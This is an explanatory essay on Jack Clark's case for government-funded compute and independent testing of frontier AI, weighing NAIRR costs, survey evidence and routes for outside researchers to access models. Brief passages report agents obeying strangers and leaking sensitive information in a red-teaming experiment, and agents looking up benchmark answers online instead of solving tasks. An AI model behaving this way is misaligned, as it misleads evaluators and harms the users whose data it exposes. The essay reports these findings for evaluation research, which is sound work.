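# Jack Clark's case for government-funded computing power so that academics can measure frontier AI

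## What Clark proposed, and the gap between universities and companies

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that governments should pay for computers powerful enough for university researchers to study AI systems close to the most advanced ones, and for better tests of such systems. Companies would still build the leading models, but outsiders would gain the means to check them.

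The first request concerns compute, the processing power needed to train or run an AI model. It is usually measured in chips or chip-hours, and most of the chips are GPUs, graphics processors that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Newer systems keep replacing them, which matters to anyone trying to catch up. The second request concerns evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and testbeds, shared set-ups of data, tools and machines on which many people can test AI systems in the same way.

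Clark worked at OpenAI when it released the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and helped found Anthropic in 2021. He writes Import AI, a newsletter about AI research. He has also measured AI from outside these companies. In 2022 he was co-chair of the AI Index, an annual Stanford report that tracks the field by counting papers, patents and models. He has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic sells access to the kind of models he wants outsiders to test.

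Clark wanted Congress to fund a public computer for research, an idea that did not originate with him. In early 2020 Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, asked the federal government for a task force on a national research cloud, and Congress ordered one in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Stanford HAI (2021) then published its own blueprint, which thanked Clark among its outside experts. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) later published a plan for a National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, which would give researchers and students shared access to computing power, data, teaching tools and help in using them. A two-year pilot opened in January 2024, according to CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Clark emphasised pairing the computing power with tests, and wanted NAIRR to work alongside testbeds at the National Institute of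 Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency.

### The statements in order

- On 28 August 2021 Whittlestone and Clark, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments invest in their own capacity to measure AI systems. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.
- In June 2022 Anthropic sent the government a comment on the task force's first findings about NAIRR.
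- On 29 September 2022 Clark, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, asked the Senate Commerce Committee for both halves of the programme, the academic compute and the testing. He disclosed in a footnote that an Anthropic model had written most of the conclusion, including its endorsement of NAIRR.
- On 26 January 2023 Clark, in *Information Markets and AI Development*, a book chapter, discussed how to gauge AI progress from trends in the technical literature.
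- In April 2023 Anthropic published a memo urging Congress to give NIST more money.
- On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the company supported both NIST funding and NAIRR. Without measurement, he said, regulation would be "a rubber stamp", as reported in FedScoop's *Billions flooding into private AI creation poses regulatory challenge, lawmakers told* (2023).
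- On 6 February 2024 Clark, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, made the case for NAIRR to the House Science Committee. Anthropic had by then endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to put the resource on a permanent footing, and joined the pilot as one of 25 non-governmental partners.

Clark made most of the argument in the two testimonies. In the Senate one, he said that universities ran most large-scale AI experiments from the 1960s until 2010. The compute used in the largest experiments then grew more than 300,000-fold in about a decade, and companies took over because few academics could pay for it. He argued that academics also help examine new technologies for safety and social effects, so some of that scrutiny is lost when they stop working at the frontier. He pointed out that particle physicists already share enormous public machines, and said AI researchers could do the same.

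Clark's statements differ on how close to the frontier academics should work. In 2022 he expected companies to go on defining the frontier, and asked only that academics run experiments "sufficiently close to it" to help with safety checks. In 2024 he told the House that NAIRR should help academics "work at the same scale as industry", though elsewhere in the same testimony he wrote of capabilities "on par with (or near to)" those of companies. Matching industry's scale would cost much more than working near the frontier, and researchers can learn a lot from a model somewhat behind the best one without a company-sized cluster.

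Clark's own examples of useful outsiders also give his case for compute only weak support. He told the Senate that external users had discovered GPT-3 could do basic programming, and that external researchers had found harmful biases in commercial facial recognition, in a study called Gender Shades. NIST later changed its face recognition tests to take account of demographic make-up, which is a good example of measurement leading to change. But both groups needed access to existing systems rather than computing power. The GPT-3 users only had to send queries to the model, and the Gender Shades researchers tested systems already on the market.

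In his House testimony, Clark called access to companies' models "a necessary but not sufficient response". Anthropic already gave some researchers free or cheap use of its models, but he described three difficulties with relying on that. Every query costs the company money, and other companies may not want to pay for it. Staff have to teach outsiders how to get good results. Somebody also has to choose the projects, and Clark admitted that Anthropic favoured work on safety because it knew the subject, and that he could not say whether those projects were the best uses. This last problem is more serious than he made it sound, because a company that chooses who examines its models can also exclude researchers whose findings it might not like.

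### What he has said since

On 3 June, four months after the House hearing, Clark (2024) looked back in *Import AI 375* at OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold part of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. He concluded that he and his colleagues had predicted the right misuses but badly misjudged when they would happen and how much they would matter. He took from this that it is better to push for a few policies that make sense in any future. He now had doubts about licences for AI developers, worldwide pauses and new compliance bureaucracies, partly because governments rarely give up power once they have it.

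Clark still supported government measurement of AI when he dropped other ideas. "I remain confident this is a good idea!" he wrote, and listed what he had done for it, including the paper with Whittlestone and the push for NIST funding. The list has no separate entry for public compute, but it includes the testimonies in which he had asked for it.

This is in some tension with a darker passage by Clark, which Boucher, a blogger sympathetic to him, has reproduced in connection with a "public option" for AI. Clark warned that governments had little time to build their own capacity, and that companies would otherwise capture them, "carrying out a quiet and dull transfer of power". The two views are compatible. Being able to measure a technology gives a state leverage but not a veto, which is probably why measurement appeals to someone who distrusts both licensing and corporate capture.

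By 2025 Clark was writing about public compute more as an observer than as an advocate. In mid-2025, he discussed in *Import AI 414* a history of computer weather forecasting by Charles Yang, a former Department of Energy researcher, who found that the governments that did well were those willing to pay for large machines and skilled people. Clark thought the parallel with AI might not hold, because weather forecasting had obvious military value and no comparable commercial industry, whereas companies drive modern AI. The same issue covered Marin, a project by Percy Liang of Stanford and others to train models entirely in the open. Its first model had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and "nearly all" of the project's compute came from a Google programme for researchers. Clark thought the most important thing to watch was how much compute Marin would have in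 future, since openness is most valuable when it helps people reason about the true frontier.

In early 2026 Clark focused on how AI is tested. In *Import AI 447*, he described an experiment in which 20 researchers from several universities spent two weeks trying to trick AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.5. The agents obeyed strangers, leaked sensitive information and in one case kept a pointless exchange going for at least nine days. Clark wrote that evaluators, who had mostly tested single models before release, would now have to study agents in their surroundings and in contact with one another. In the previous issue, he endorsed an essay by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt on how measurement can lead to better policy. He identified a need for cheaper ways to evaluate frontier agents, audit tools that protect companies' privacy, more people,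 and probably more philanthropic money.

None of this repeats or withdraws the request for university compute. Clark remained committed to measurement from 2021 to 2026, but his call for large public computers was prominent in 2022 and 2024 and much less so afterwards.

### How wide the gap is

Clark was right that the development of large-scale models was shifting from universities to companies. Academic labs produced around 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, and by 2022 industry-only teams accounted for around 81%. The gap was widest for the family of models that includes large language models. The largest such model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model from 2020. Its developers had access to public supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but still used less than 1% of the compute that went into industry's largest model.

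The AI Index's yearly counts show the same pattern, though less steadily. Companies released 32 significant models in 2022 and universities three, according to Silicon Republic's *Industry has overtaken academia in AI dominance, report claims* (2023). For 2023, Stanford HAI lists 51 notable models from industry, 15 from academia and two from governments. The fivefold rise in academic models seems more likely to reflect a change in what the compilers chose to list than a real recovery in one year. The counts also give small and giant models equal weight, so they are a poor measure of the scale of the experiments.

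Prices are more informative on that point. Clark gave the House committee Anthropic's estimates of what it cost to train a single frontier system, which drew on the company's own training runs and on published papers:

| Period | Cost of one frontier system |
|---|---|
| Before 2020 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 2020 | $1 million to $5 million |
| 2021 and 2022 | $10 million to $20 million |
| 2022 and 2023 | $50 million to $100 million |
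| 2024 and 2025 (forecast) | hundreds of millions |
| End of 2025 and after (forecast) | possibly $1 billion |

A university could cover the first sum with ordinary grants. Within about four years the price had risen at least 500-fold. These numbers come from one company, and outsiders cannot audit the runs behind them, but the orders of magnitude matter more here than the exact figures. Clark added that Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs by the end of 2024, worth about $10.5 billion at retail prices.

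At Amodei's hearing the year before, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that "no government agency is going to be able to match the resources" going into AI. He cited an estimate of $10 billion a month for start-ups pursuing human-like AI, which he put at ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. If Russell was right, working at industry's scale was already out of reach in 2023, and only Clark's more modest goal of getting sufficiently close was worth arguing about.

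That version has some merit, because the cost of training a once-frontier model falls very fast. In *Import AI 375*, Clark cited a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and roughly estimated that the same job would cost $250 in 2024. It may therefore be more useful to measure the gap in years than in dollars. Universities can afford to train models that were at the frontier some years ago, and the question is how much public money could shorten that delay.

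In *Import AI 358*, published on 29 January, Clark (2024) reported on a team that tried to train language models on a US government supercomputer called Frontier, at Oak Ridge. The team ran a trillion-parameter model for only a few steps, using 3,072 of the machine's 75,264 GPUs (about 4%), so there was room to scale up. But Frontier uses AMD chips and most AI software is written for Nvidia's, so the researchers had to rewrite a good deal of code before they could begin, and they expected more debugging at larger sizes. Clark called this work the government's biggest public training run, but noted that it was small beside industry's. He wrote that it was "up to the government" whether to accept second place.

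More recent evidence concerns researchers rather than models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers 34,828 papers that selective computer science conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, of which 5,889 dealt with foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models. Researchers with more GPUs were cited more and had higher acceptance rates at eight conferences. However, the research team acknowledges that rich and famous institutions tend to have more resources of every kind, and concludes on the project's web page, *Chasing Compute*, that adding GPUs does not in itself bring more impact.

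Some academics also dispute the assumption that universities cannot train models at all. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked academic researchers what hardware they had and then measured how long it would take to train existing models on it. As the title suggests, a lab short of money can often make up for it by training for longer. This works for small models but not for a system that occupies thousands of chips for months.

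*Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, reports the evidence most at odds with Clark's case. Its survey of American AI researchers found that compute was not the main constraint for most of them, and that academics and industry researchers reported similar levels of use. In its own report on the survey, CSET adds that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry. This fits poorly with Clark's claim to the House that universities lose talent because the big systems are elsewhere. When asked what governments could usefully provide, most respondents chose grant money, though many also chose compute, and some doubted that the government should supply it.

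However, an average over the whole profession can hide the people Clark had in mind. Most AI researchers do not work on anything like a frontier model and have no need to. The heaviest users of compute in the survey were the most worried about running short of it, and they were more likely than other respondents to put additional compute at the top of their budgets. So the shortage looks real for a minority of academics, and universities would depend on that minority to run experiments near the frontier.

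## Public computing power for large university experiments

Under Clark's plan, the government pays for a large cluster, a set of GPUs wired together to work on one job, and a panel decides who may use it. University teams then build models close to the frontier, or study existing ones, and publish what they learn. No team can build anything large if the panel gives everyone a small share of the cluster. If the teams keep their results private, the public will have paid for a second set of laboratories that keep their work secret.

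The NAIRR Task Force proposed that staff answer small starter requests, worth about $1,000 of computing, within two weeks. Panels would meet every quarter to review larger requests, with stricter review for bigger ones. They could approve, reduce or refuse a request, or send the applicant to a different machine. Federal agencies would give out a separate share through their own grants, and the managers could keep 5 to 10% of the total for urgent work. The Task Force also wanted a public register of projects and expected users to publish data, code and papers as far as possible.

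Clark gave the House committee several reasons for government-funded computing power. One amounts to accountability, though he did not use that word. He wanted NAIRR to host openly available models and run experiments on them, so that it could become "a legitimate third-party" for judging their safety and possible misuse. Another reason was training people. To stop universities losing talent to companies, he suggested longer university posts for scientists working directly on NAIRR, or federal jobs connected to it. He also hoped academics would work on useful applications that companies neglect.

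Clark gave a further reason that month in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor. He feared that "a really narrow set of actors" would hold insights that are "hard to publish". Google had once published the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. By early 2024, Google shared little about how its Gemini models worked, and OpenAI released very little about its most advanced research. Clark's warning also applied to his employer, Anthropic, which said that it published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons.

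A public cluster would let academics rediscover and publish some of what the companies know, but it would not make the companies publish, so it means paying for the same knowledge twice. This can still be worth the money. Albergotti describes how IBM conceived RISC, a simpler kind of processor, in 1975 and set it aside because it had no business use for it. Berkeley researchers heard of it five years later and developed it with government funding, and RISC processors now run nearly every smartphone. But the Berkeley researchers could do this only because word of the idea had got out of IBM.

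### The cluster Anthropic asked for

In June 2022 Anthropic proposed a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, built up over several years, at a cost of roughly $4 billion for three years. The proposal was one of 23 responses to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). About 30% of the capacity could go to teams trying to build industry-scale systems. Those teams would face a stricter review of their work's effects on society, and the reviewers might favour teams that planned to share the finished model with other NAIRR users. Most of the remaining capacity would go to a broad range of researchers.

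Anthropic advised starting small, with rented cloud computing, existing datasets, a catalogue of tests and enough engineers to help users. Its one firm condition was that this first version support at least one experiment training a single model on more than 100 chips. That was modest even then, since Meta had recently trained a model on over 900 GPUs. The experiment was meant to expose faults early, because large groups of machines fail in ways that small ones do not.

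Spending $4 billion on 100,000 GPUs over three years works out to $40,000 per GPU, or about $13,300 a year. If every chip ran continuously, an hour on one GPU would cost $1.52; if the chips sat idle half the time, each useful hour would cost about $3. These figures are rough because Anthropic did not divide the total between chips, power and staff. At the lower rate, a month on 100 chips would cost about $110,000, which a well-funded university group might raise by itself. The share for industry-scale projects comes to 30,000 GPUs, or $400 million a year.

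The Task Force asked for much less:

| | Anthropic, 2022 | NAIRR Task Force, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $4 billion over three years | $2.6 billion over six years |
| Average per year | $1.33 billion | $433 million |
| Scale | about 100,000 GPUs | at least one machine able to train models with a trillion parameters |

Only $2.25 billion of the Task Force's total was for the resources themselves, and that had to cover data, software and training materials as well as computers. If all of it had been spent on GPUs at the price Anthropic used, it would have bought about 28,000, slightly fewer than Anthropic wanted for the largest projects alone.

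### What the frontier costs in 2026

Clark's forecasts to the House about training costs can now be checked against nearly three years of data. He was more cautious about $1 billion runs, which he called only "not beyond the realm of possibility", than about runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

The forecast of training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars held up well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated the cost of training 45 frontier models and found that it grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $100 million in 2023 to about $580 million in 2025 and $1.4 billion in 2026. The most expensive known run is somewhat below that projection. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the group's data up to July 2026, and the top figure is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost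 of GPT-4. The data cover only some models, so they may well be missing a $1 billion run.

The price of a single training run understates what a laboratory needs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training of the models it released. The rest went on such things as trial runs, synthetic training data and basic research. A newcomer who already knew what worked could avoid much of that expense. So when companies stop publishing their research, they strengthen Clark's case for a public cluster, but they also make it more expensive for academics to get useful results from one.

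Company budgets have since grown far beyond the 2022 request. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, it takes Anthropic less than six weeks to spend the three-year cost of the public cluster it proposed. Epoch AI also reports testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

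### Can a public cluster stay close enough?

These budgets suggest that universities will have one or two orders of magnitude less computing power than the leading AI companies, whatever Congress does. Epoch AI put Google DeepMind's computing power in late 2025 at the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the public cluster of 100,000 GPUs that Anthropic proposed had used only H100s, DeepMind would have had 10 to 25 times as much computing power. If the cluster had used A100s, the usual choice in 2022 and about a third as fast, DeepMind would have had 30 to 75 times as much.

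But academics need only enough chips for one good experiment at a time, not a company's whole stock, which the company divides among many experiments and products. This is why the 30% share matters. Clark put the cost of a frontier training run in 2022 and 2023 at $50 million to $100 million, so $400 million a year would have paid for four to eight runs. At 2026 prices it might pay for one, with little left over for trial and error. Academics would still be in a much better position than one would guess from the chip counts, which supports Clark's more modest aim of working near the frontier.

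The growth of company spending is a harder problem. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. At those rates, a flat public budget would shrink relative to theirs by a factor of three or four each year, and by a factor of 27 to 64 over the three years of Anthropic's plan. The Task Force planned for obsolescence by scheduling a new purchase every two years, but each would be fixed at $750 million. Staying near the frontier would take a budget that grows several-fold a year, which no science agency is likely to get, so university models would fall further behind company models.

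Research into how large models learn, or why a training method makes them less honest, should keep much of its value even if the model studied is two years old. But someone who wants to know whether the newest model can help make a weapon has to test that model rather than a university's copy of an older one.

### A few large projects or many small ones

A writer in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market think tank Manhattan Institute, argued that NAIRR would spread its money too thinly. With $430 million, it could fund only a few big projects a year, and perhaps none after paying for administration, education and small grants. The writer wanted NAIRR to drop large research projects and concentrate on teaching and talent.

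To find people to survey, Gelles and colleagues identified 27,172 researchers at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021. If those researchers split the 70,000 GPUs left over in Anthropic's plan equally, each would get about two and a half. That is enough for a lot of good science, but not for work near the frontier. A team that took the entire share for large projects would be using as many GPUs as 11,000 of those researchers combined.

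Anthropic's fixed share answers the objection fairly well, because large projects would not have to compete with thousands of small ones, and would probably lose if they did. Anthropic noted that Canada's public research computing service had enough GPUs in 2022 to meet only 24% of what researchers asked for. A panel with so few GPUs to allocate has to disappoint most applicants, and one enormous grant would disappoint many more. Tougher review of bigger requests also makes large projects less likely to be funded.

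CSET warned that large-scale public compute could widen existing inequalities between researchers, since those who already use the most are best placed to use more. This drawback of favouring big projects is acceptable to someone who mainly wants independent scrutiny of frontier models, because a few strong teams are more useful for that than thousands of people with two GPUs each. It is a bigger problem for NAIRR, whose supporters promoted it as a way to "democratize" AI research, a word Anthropic also used. Anthropic suggested judging NAIRR by the geographical spread of grants, the percentage of requests met and the days it took to start a project, but a resource could do well on all of these without producing any useful findings about frontier models.

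A public panel would still improve on the arrangement Clark described to the House, in which Anthropic chose which outsiders to help, because a panel has no product to protect. Panels do have their own preferences, though, and academics may be reluctant to fund a rival's giant experiment.

### Chips or people

The best evidence that universities lack people more than chips is a survey that Gelles and her colleagues ran with CSET in mid-2022, which CSET published in 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*. It drew 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, and about two thirds of those who finished worked in academia. 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

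Respondents rated each factor separately and could call all of them important, so the City Journal writer was wrong to take the 90% to mean that nearly everyone saw talent as the most severe limitation. A question that forced a choice was a better test. If the budget for their current project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy compute.

However, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they did not have enough compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. People also tend to plan research around the machines they have. One respondent said they deliberately chose projects that compute would not block, and thought there were "several lifetimes worth" of them. A researcher who has never had 10,000 GPUs is unlikely to remember turning down an experiment that needed them,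 so a survey like this will miss much of the work Clark had in mind.

The survey also predates ChatGPT by a few months, and its respondents came from a pool of about 31,000 contacts. More of them strongly agreed that better algorithms would drive the next decade of progress (53%) than that more compute would (40%). AI companies have since invested enormous sums in compute.

Clark answers that the cluster would help produce people who can train large models, because nobody learns to do so without a large machine. This argument has some merit, but it works only if experienced staff are there to teach and keep the machine running. Anthropic asked for dedicated engineers from the beginning. Some survey respondents made a similar point, and one wanted technical staff to manage the move to government machines. A cluster would also not help universities match the pay that companies offer.

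If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the $400 million for large projects would employ 2,000 of them. They would probably produce more AI research in total than a handful of giant experiments, but they could not run those experiments. The talent objection is therefore persuasive if the aim is to help American AI research in general, but much less so if the aim is to let a few outsiders study systems like those inside the companies.

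### Models that a public cluster should not build

Public compute might also help someone build a dangerous model. Heim and Anderljung (2022) raised this concern in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, written on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford. They feared that criminals, propagandists or autocratic governments could misuse general-purpose models trained at public expense. Even a model built with good intentions could be misused, since someone could use an AI drug-discovery tool to design toxic substances.

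They proposed stricter safeguards for projects that used more compute. A team with a small allocation would describe its plans, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. A team with a very large allocation would follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks and go through a longer review, with rules about what it could publish. It might also have to admit outside auditors, or testers who try to make the model misbehave, or give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for any flaws they found. They suggested setting the thresholds as a fraction of the compute used for the final training of the leading models, with different levels for different fields.

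Anthropic's stricter review for industry-scale projects follows the same logic. It works well with a public cluster because applicants must state how much compute they want before they start, so the panel can refuse a worrying project before the model is trained.

Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, however. Protein-folding models need far less of it than language models, and a small biological model could be more dangerous than a large chatbot. Heim and Anderljung recognised this and suggested extra rules for risky domains. Their thresholds would also rise as the leading models grew, so a project that needed an audit one year might not need one a few years later, even though it was no safer.

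Publishing, the last step of Clark's plan, poses a more serious difficulty. Albergotti cites David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher, who warns that people can download an open model, disable its safety features and abuse it. Heim and Anderljung proposed that NAIRR keep the riskier models on its own servers and give researchers access through an API, an interface for sending queries to a model without holding a copy. They wanted the API to be flexible enough for researchers to retrain a model or study its inner workings. Teams could then publish their findings without releasing the model. A government body would control access, much as the companies do now, but it would have less reason to hide bad news about the model. The danger is also limited, because a university model some way behind the frontier would add little to what people can already do with the companies' models.

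## How academics would measure companies' models

Clark argues for independent testing because he expects it to give governments facts about AI from someone other than the companies selling it, and to lead developers to improve whatever they know outsiders will test. Neither effect requires a university to train a large model, so this part of his programme could cost far less than a public cluster.

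### What governments would measure

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, or gathering information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, or repeating the measurement over time. They wanted governments to examine AI systems already on the market for bias, robustness (whether a system still works when conditions change) and potential misuse. They also wanted officials to follow research by counting papers, tracking scores on standard tests and estimating how much compute went into notable results. In fields of special interest, such as medical diagnosis or cyberattack, a government could assess how close the technology was to practical use.

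Officials would choose the questions and keep the datasets and tools, while universities and companies could do much of the technical work. Whittlestone and Clark expected the civil servants involved to become useful advisers on other AI policy too. They warned that if governments stayed out, industry could capture the standards and "mark their own work".

They also saw that the plan could fail even if it were funded, because a government might set up a measurement office whose results policymakers didn't use. They therefore suggested small pilot projects, each tied to a need that some department already had, such as a competition to find weaknesses in widely used computer vision systems.

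In a footnote, they limited the plan to what an ordinary customer could find out. Governments would test commercial products without seeking "privileged access to internal IP". That was reasonable when the main worry was biased software already on sale, but it seriously restricts anyone who wants to know how a company uses its unreleased models or how well it monitors them, because a customer can learn very little about either.

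### The face recognition example

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study, Gender Shades, found that commercial face recognition systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM, one of the companies involved, updated its system in response. In 2019 NIST published results for more than a hundred such systems, along with some 1,200 pages of technical analysis. It found significant differences between demographic groups.

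Clark presented this to the Senate in 2022 as a way to turn an academic discovery into routine government testing. NIST could test most of an industry and repeat the tests later, while two researchers could carry out only a single audit. Whittlestone and Clark had mentioned that Gender Shades itself built on a dataset and a method that NIST had developed earlier. This helps the case for public funding, since it shows government measurement supporting academic work.

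Gender Shades probably contributed to NIST's decision to broaden its test, though the order of events does not prove a causal link. Face recognition is unusually easy to score, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. People can ask a language model almost anything, and they disagree about which answers are harmful.

In early 2026, in *Import AI 446*, Clark was still arguing for measurement in general. He wrote that measuring a property of a system makes it visible, and that people can then work out how to connect it to governance. He repeated Jacob Steinhardt's comparisons with carbon dioxide monitoring, which helps people think about climate change, and satellite images of methane leaks, which give gas companies a reason to build better equipment. Clark also mentioned that he had built teams at Anthropic to measure its models' dangerous abilities and their effects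 on society and the economy.

Developers may, however, raise a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Some agents searched the web for the test's answers instead of solving the problems. A government that published only the scores would have rewarded this behavior.

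### The request to NIST

To fund public testing, Anthropic asked Congress in April 2023 to give NIST's AI programmes $15 million more than they had received that year and 22 more posts, which would double their staff. It made the request in *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*. NIST had already requested $5 million of the money and about 11 of the posts, so Anthropic was adding $10 million and roughly 11 posts. According to Anthropic, Congress had last fully met NIST's requests for AI funding and staff in the 2020 budget.

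The new staff would catalogue existing evaluations, check their scientific validity and design better ones. They could also build a testbed for language models, similar to NIST's face recognition test. Developers could voluntarily use it to look for risks before releasing a model and to compare it with the best available models.

Testing before release would have let NIST see more of a model than a customer can, and Whittlestone and Clark had not proposed going that far. But a company that expected an embarrassing result could stay away from a voluntary testbed. Companies would have a strong incentive to take part only if customers or governments refused to buy untested models.

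The sum was about a ninetieth of the average annual cost of the public cluster that Anthropic had proposed a year earlier. It now looks small even for a single organisation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before August 2026.

### Three routes to a model

Outsiders can examine a model by querying it through an API, by running it on public compute if its weights are open, or by persuading the company that made it to show them what it normally keeps private. These routes differ more in whose permission a researcher needs than in how much computing they take. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) treats what to open, and to whom, as a distinct policy question.

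| Route | Approximate cost | Whose permission | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | $24 for a small study of GPT-3; $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks | the company's | how a model on sale behaves |
| Open-weight model on public compute | $8,000 for a week on 16 GPUs | the panel that allocates the compute | behaviour and inner workings, in a form others can repeat |
| Access inside a company | mostly expert staff | the company's | unreleased models, safeguards and internal evidence |

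### Sending queries through an API

*Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, a 2022 paper by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the strongest evidence that useful scrutiny can be cheap. It estimates that a study that found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 cost about $24. The researchers had probably sent fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and received answers of similar length, which makes about 400,000 tokens at $0.06 per thousand.

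Anderljung and his co-authors used $100 as a safe upper limit for the cost of one such study. They calculated that the money needed to train one model the size of DeepMind's Gopher, about $9.5 million, could pay for five studies by each of 19,000 American AI doctoral students. This is a strong argument against spending the money on training new models if the main aim is to have more people scrutinise existing ones.

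Agents cost more to test than chatbots because they make many calls to a model during each task. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000, or less than $2 each, on 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, using nine models and nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of those benchmarks at roughly $800 in API fees. This is more than 30 times the estimate for the GPT-3 study, but an ordinary research grant can still cover it.

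These figures will not hold for every model or task. In September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.40. An agent that works on one problem for many hours also uses far more tokens than one that books a flight, and a careful evaluator has to run each task several times. Steinhardt was right to ask for cheaper ways to evaluate frontier agents.

Even so, labour probably costs more than queries. Kapoor's team reported that before they built their shared system, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, eight such weeks come to about $31,000, against $800 in fees. Running the tests one after another could take weeks more. The team wrote software that spread the work across hundreds of rented machines and cut the time to hours. This is close to what Clark meant by a testbed, and it saves other academics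 from repeating the engineering.

Someone also has to look at what the agents did. Besides the agents that looked up answers, the team found some that booked flights with the wrong credit card. It also had to discard one set of results it had paid for, because of a data leak in the software that gave the models their tools and instructions.

Academics with a bigger budget would still need companies' permission to test their models. Kapoor's team found that some providers replaced a model with another version under the same name without notice. OpenAI also removed a setting from its API, which broke several of the agents the team was testing. Whittlestone and Clark had argued in 2021 that frequent updates made continual monitoring necessary. If nobody outside the company knows which version a researcher tested, a later researcher who gets a different result cannot tell whether the first result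 was wrong or the model has changed.

Companies can also shut researchers out. A researcher checking whether a model will explain how to make a weapon sends much the same queries as someone who wants the weapon, so the researcher may lose their account or fear legal action for breaking the terms of use. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) compares companies' access programmes, enforcement processes and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Mozilla recommended clear labelling of model versions and an access programme run by an independent intermediary.

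*Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which draws on interviews and a review of published papers, concludes that access to models considerably influences what researchers choose to study. As with compute, a count of blocked projects would miss those that the restrictions deterred researchers from proposing.

Clark told the House in 2024 that company-run access had problems with money, training and selection. He too wanted an intermediary, NAIRR, to help with all three. It could teach academics to use frontier models, identify the research that would benefit most from access, and then negotiate with the companies. Anderljung and colleagues had been more specific about money, suggesting that researchers be allowed to spend their NAIRR compute budgets on queries to models hosted elsewhere.

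The NAIRR pilot provided API credits, but a researcher who benefited from them called them "nowhere near a major amount of compute" in Interconnects' *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook*. More credits would be easy to buy, but getting companies to accept unwelcome projects would be harder. Anderljung's team expected access to developers' models to be the biggest challenge. They suggested that NAIRR could pay companies to take part, though payment might not persuade a company with something to hide.

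### Running open-weight models on public compute

An open-weight model removes most of these problems. Researchers have a fixed copy, so others can repeat their tests, and the developer cannot withdraw the model after an embarrassing result. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, or retrain it to see how easily its safety features can be removed. To evaluate existing tests, they can also train the model to have a hidden flaw and check whether the tests catch it.

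Measuring a frontier model takes substantial computing power, but much less than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs 13 of them, or about 16 to leave room for working memory. At about $3 per useful GPU-hour, the price implied by Anthropic's 2022 plan, a week on 16 GPUs would cost about $8,000.

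Some universities can already manage this. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that Princeton was buying 300 H100s, Harvard 384 and the University of Texas at Austin 600. For a poorer university, 16 would cost about $480,000 at the retail price Clark gave the House. Public compute could make a large difference to such a university, and a panel could support dozens of these projects without giving any one a large share of the cluster.

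Results from an open model may reveal a weakness common to many language models, but they cannot show whether a company's filters work or whether its newest closed model has a particular dangerous ability. Anderljung's team predicted in 2022 that companies would increasingly keep their best models behind APIs, both to make money and to prevent misuse. They thought a more flexible API could narrow the gap in access, but the company would have to offer one.

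### Going inside a company

Some evidence exists only inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps some of its safety information from the public, either because the information could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive. The company instead shows this material to chosen evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.
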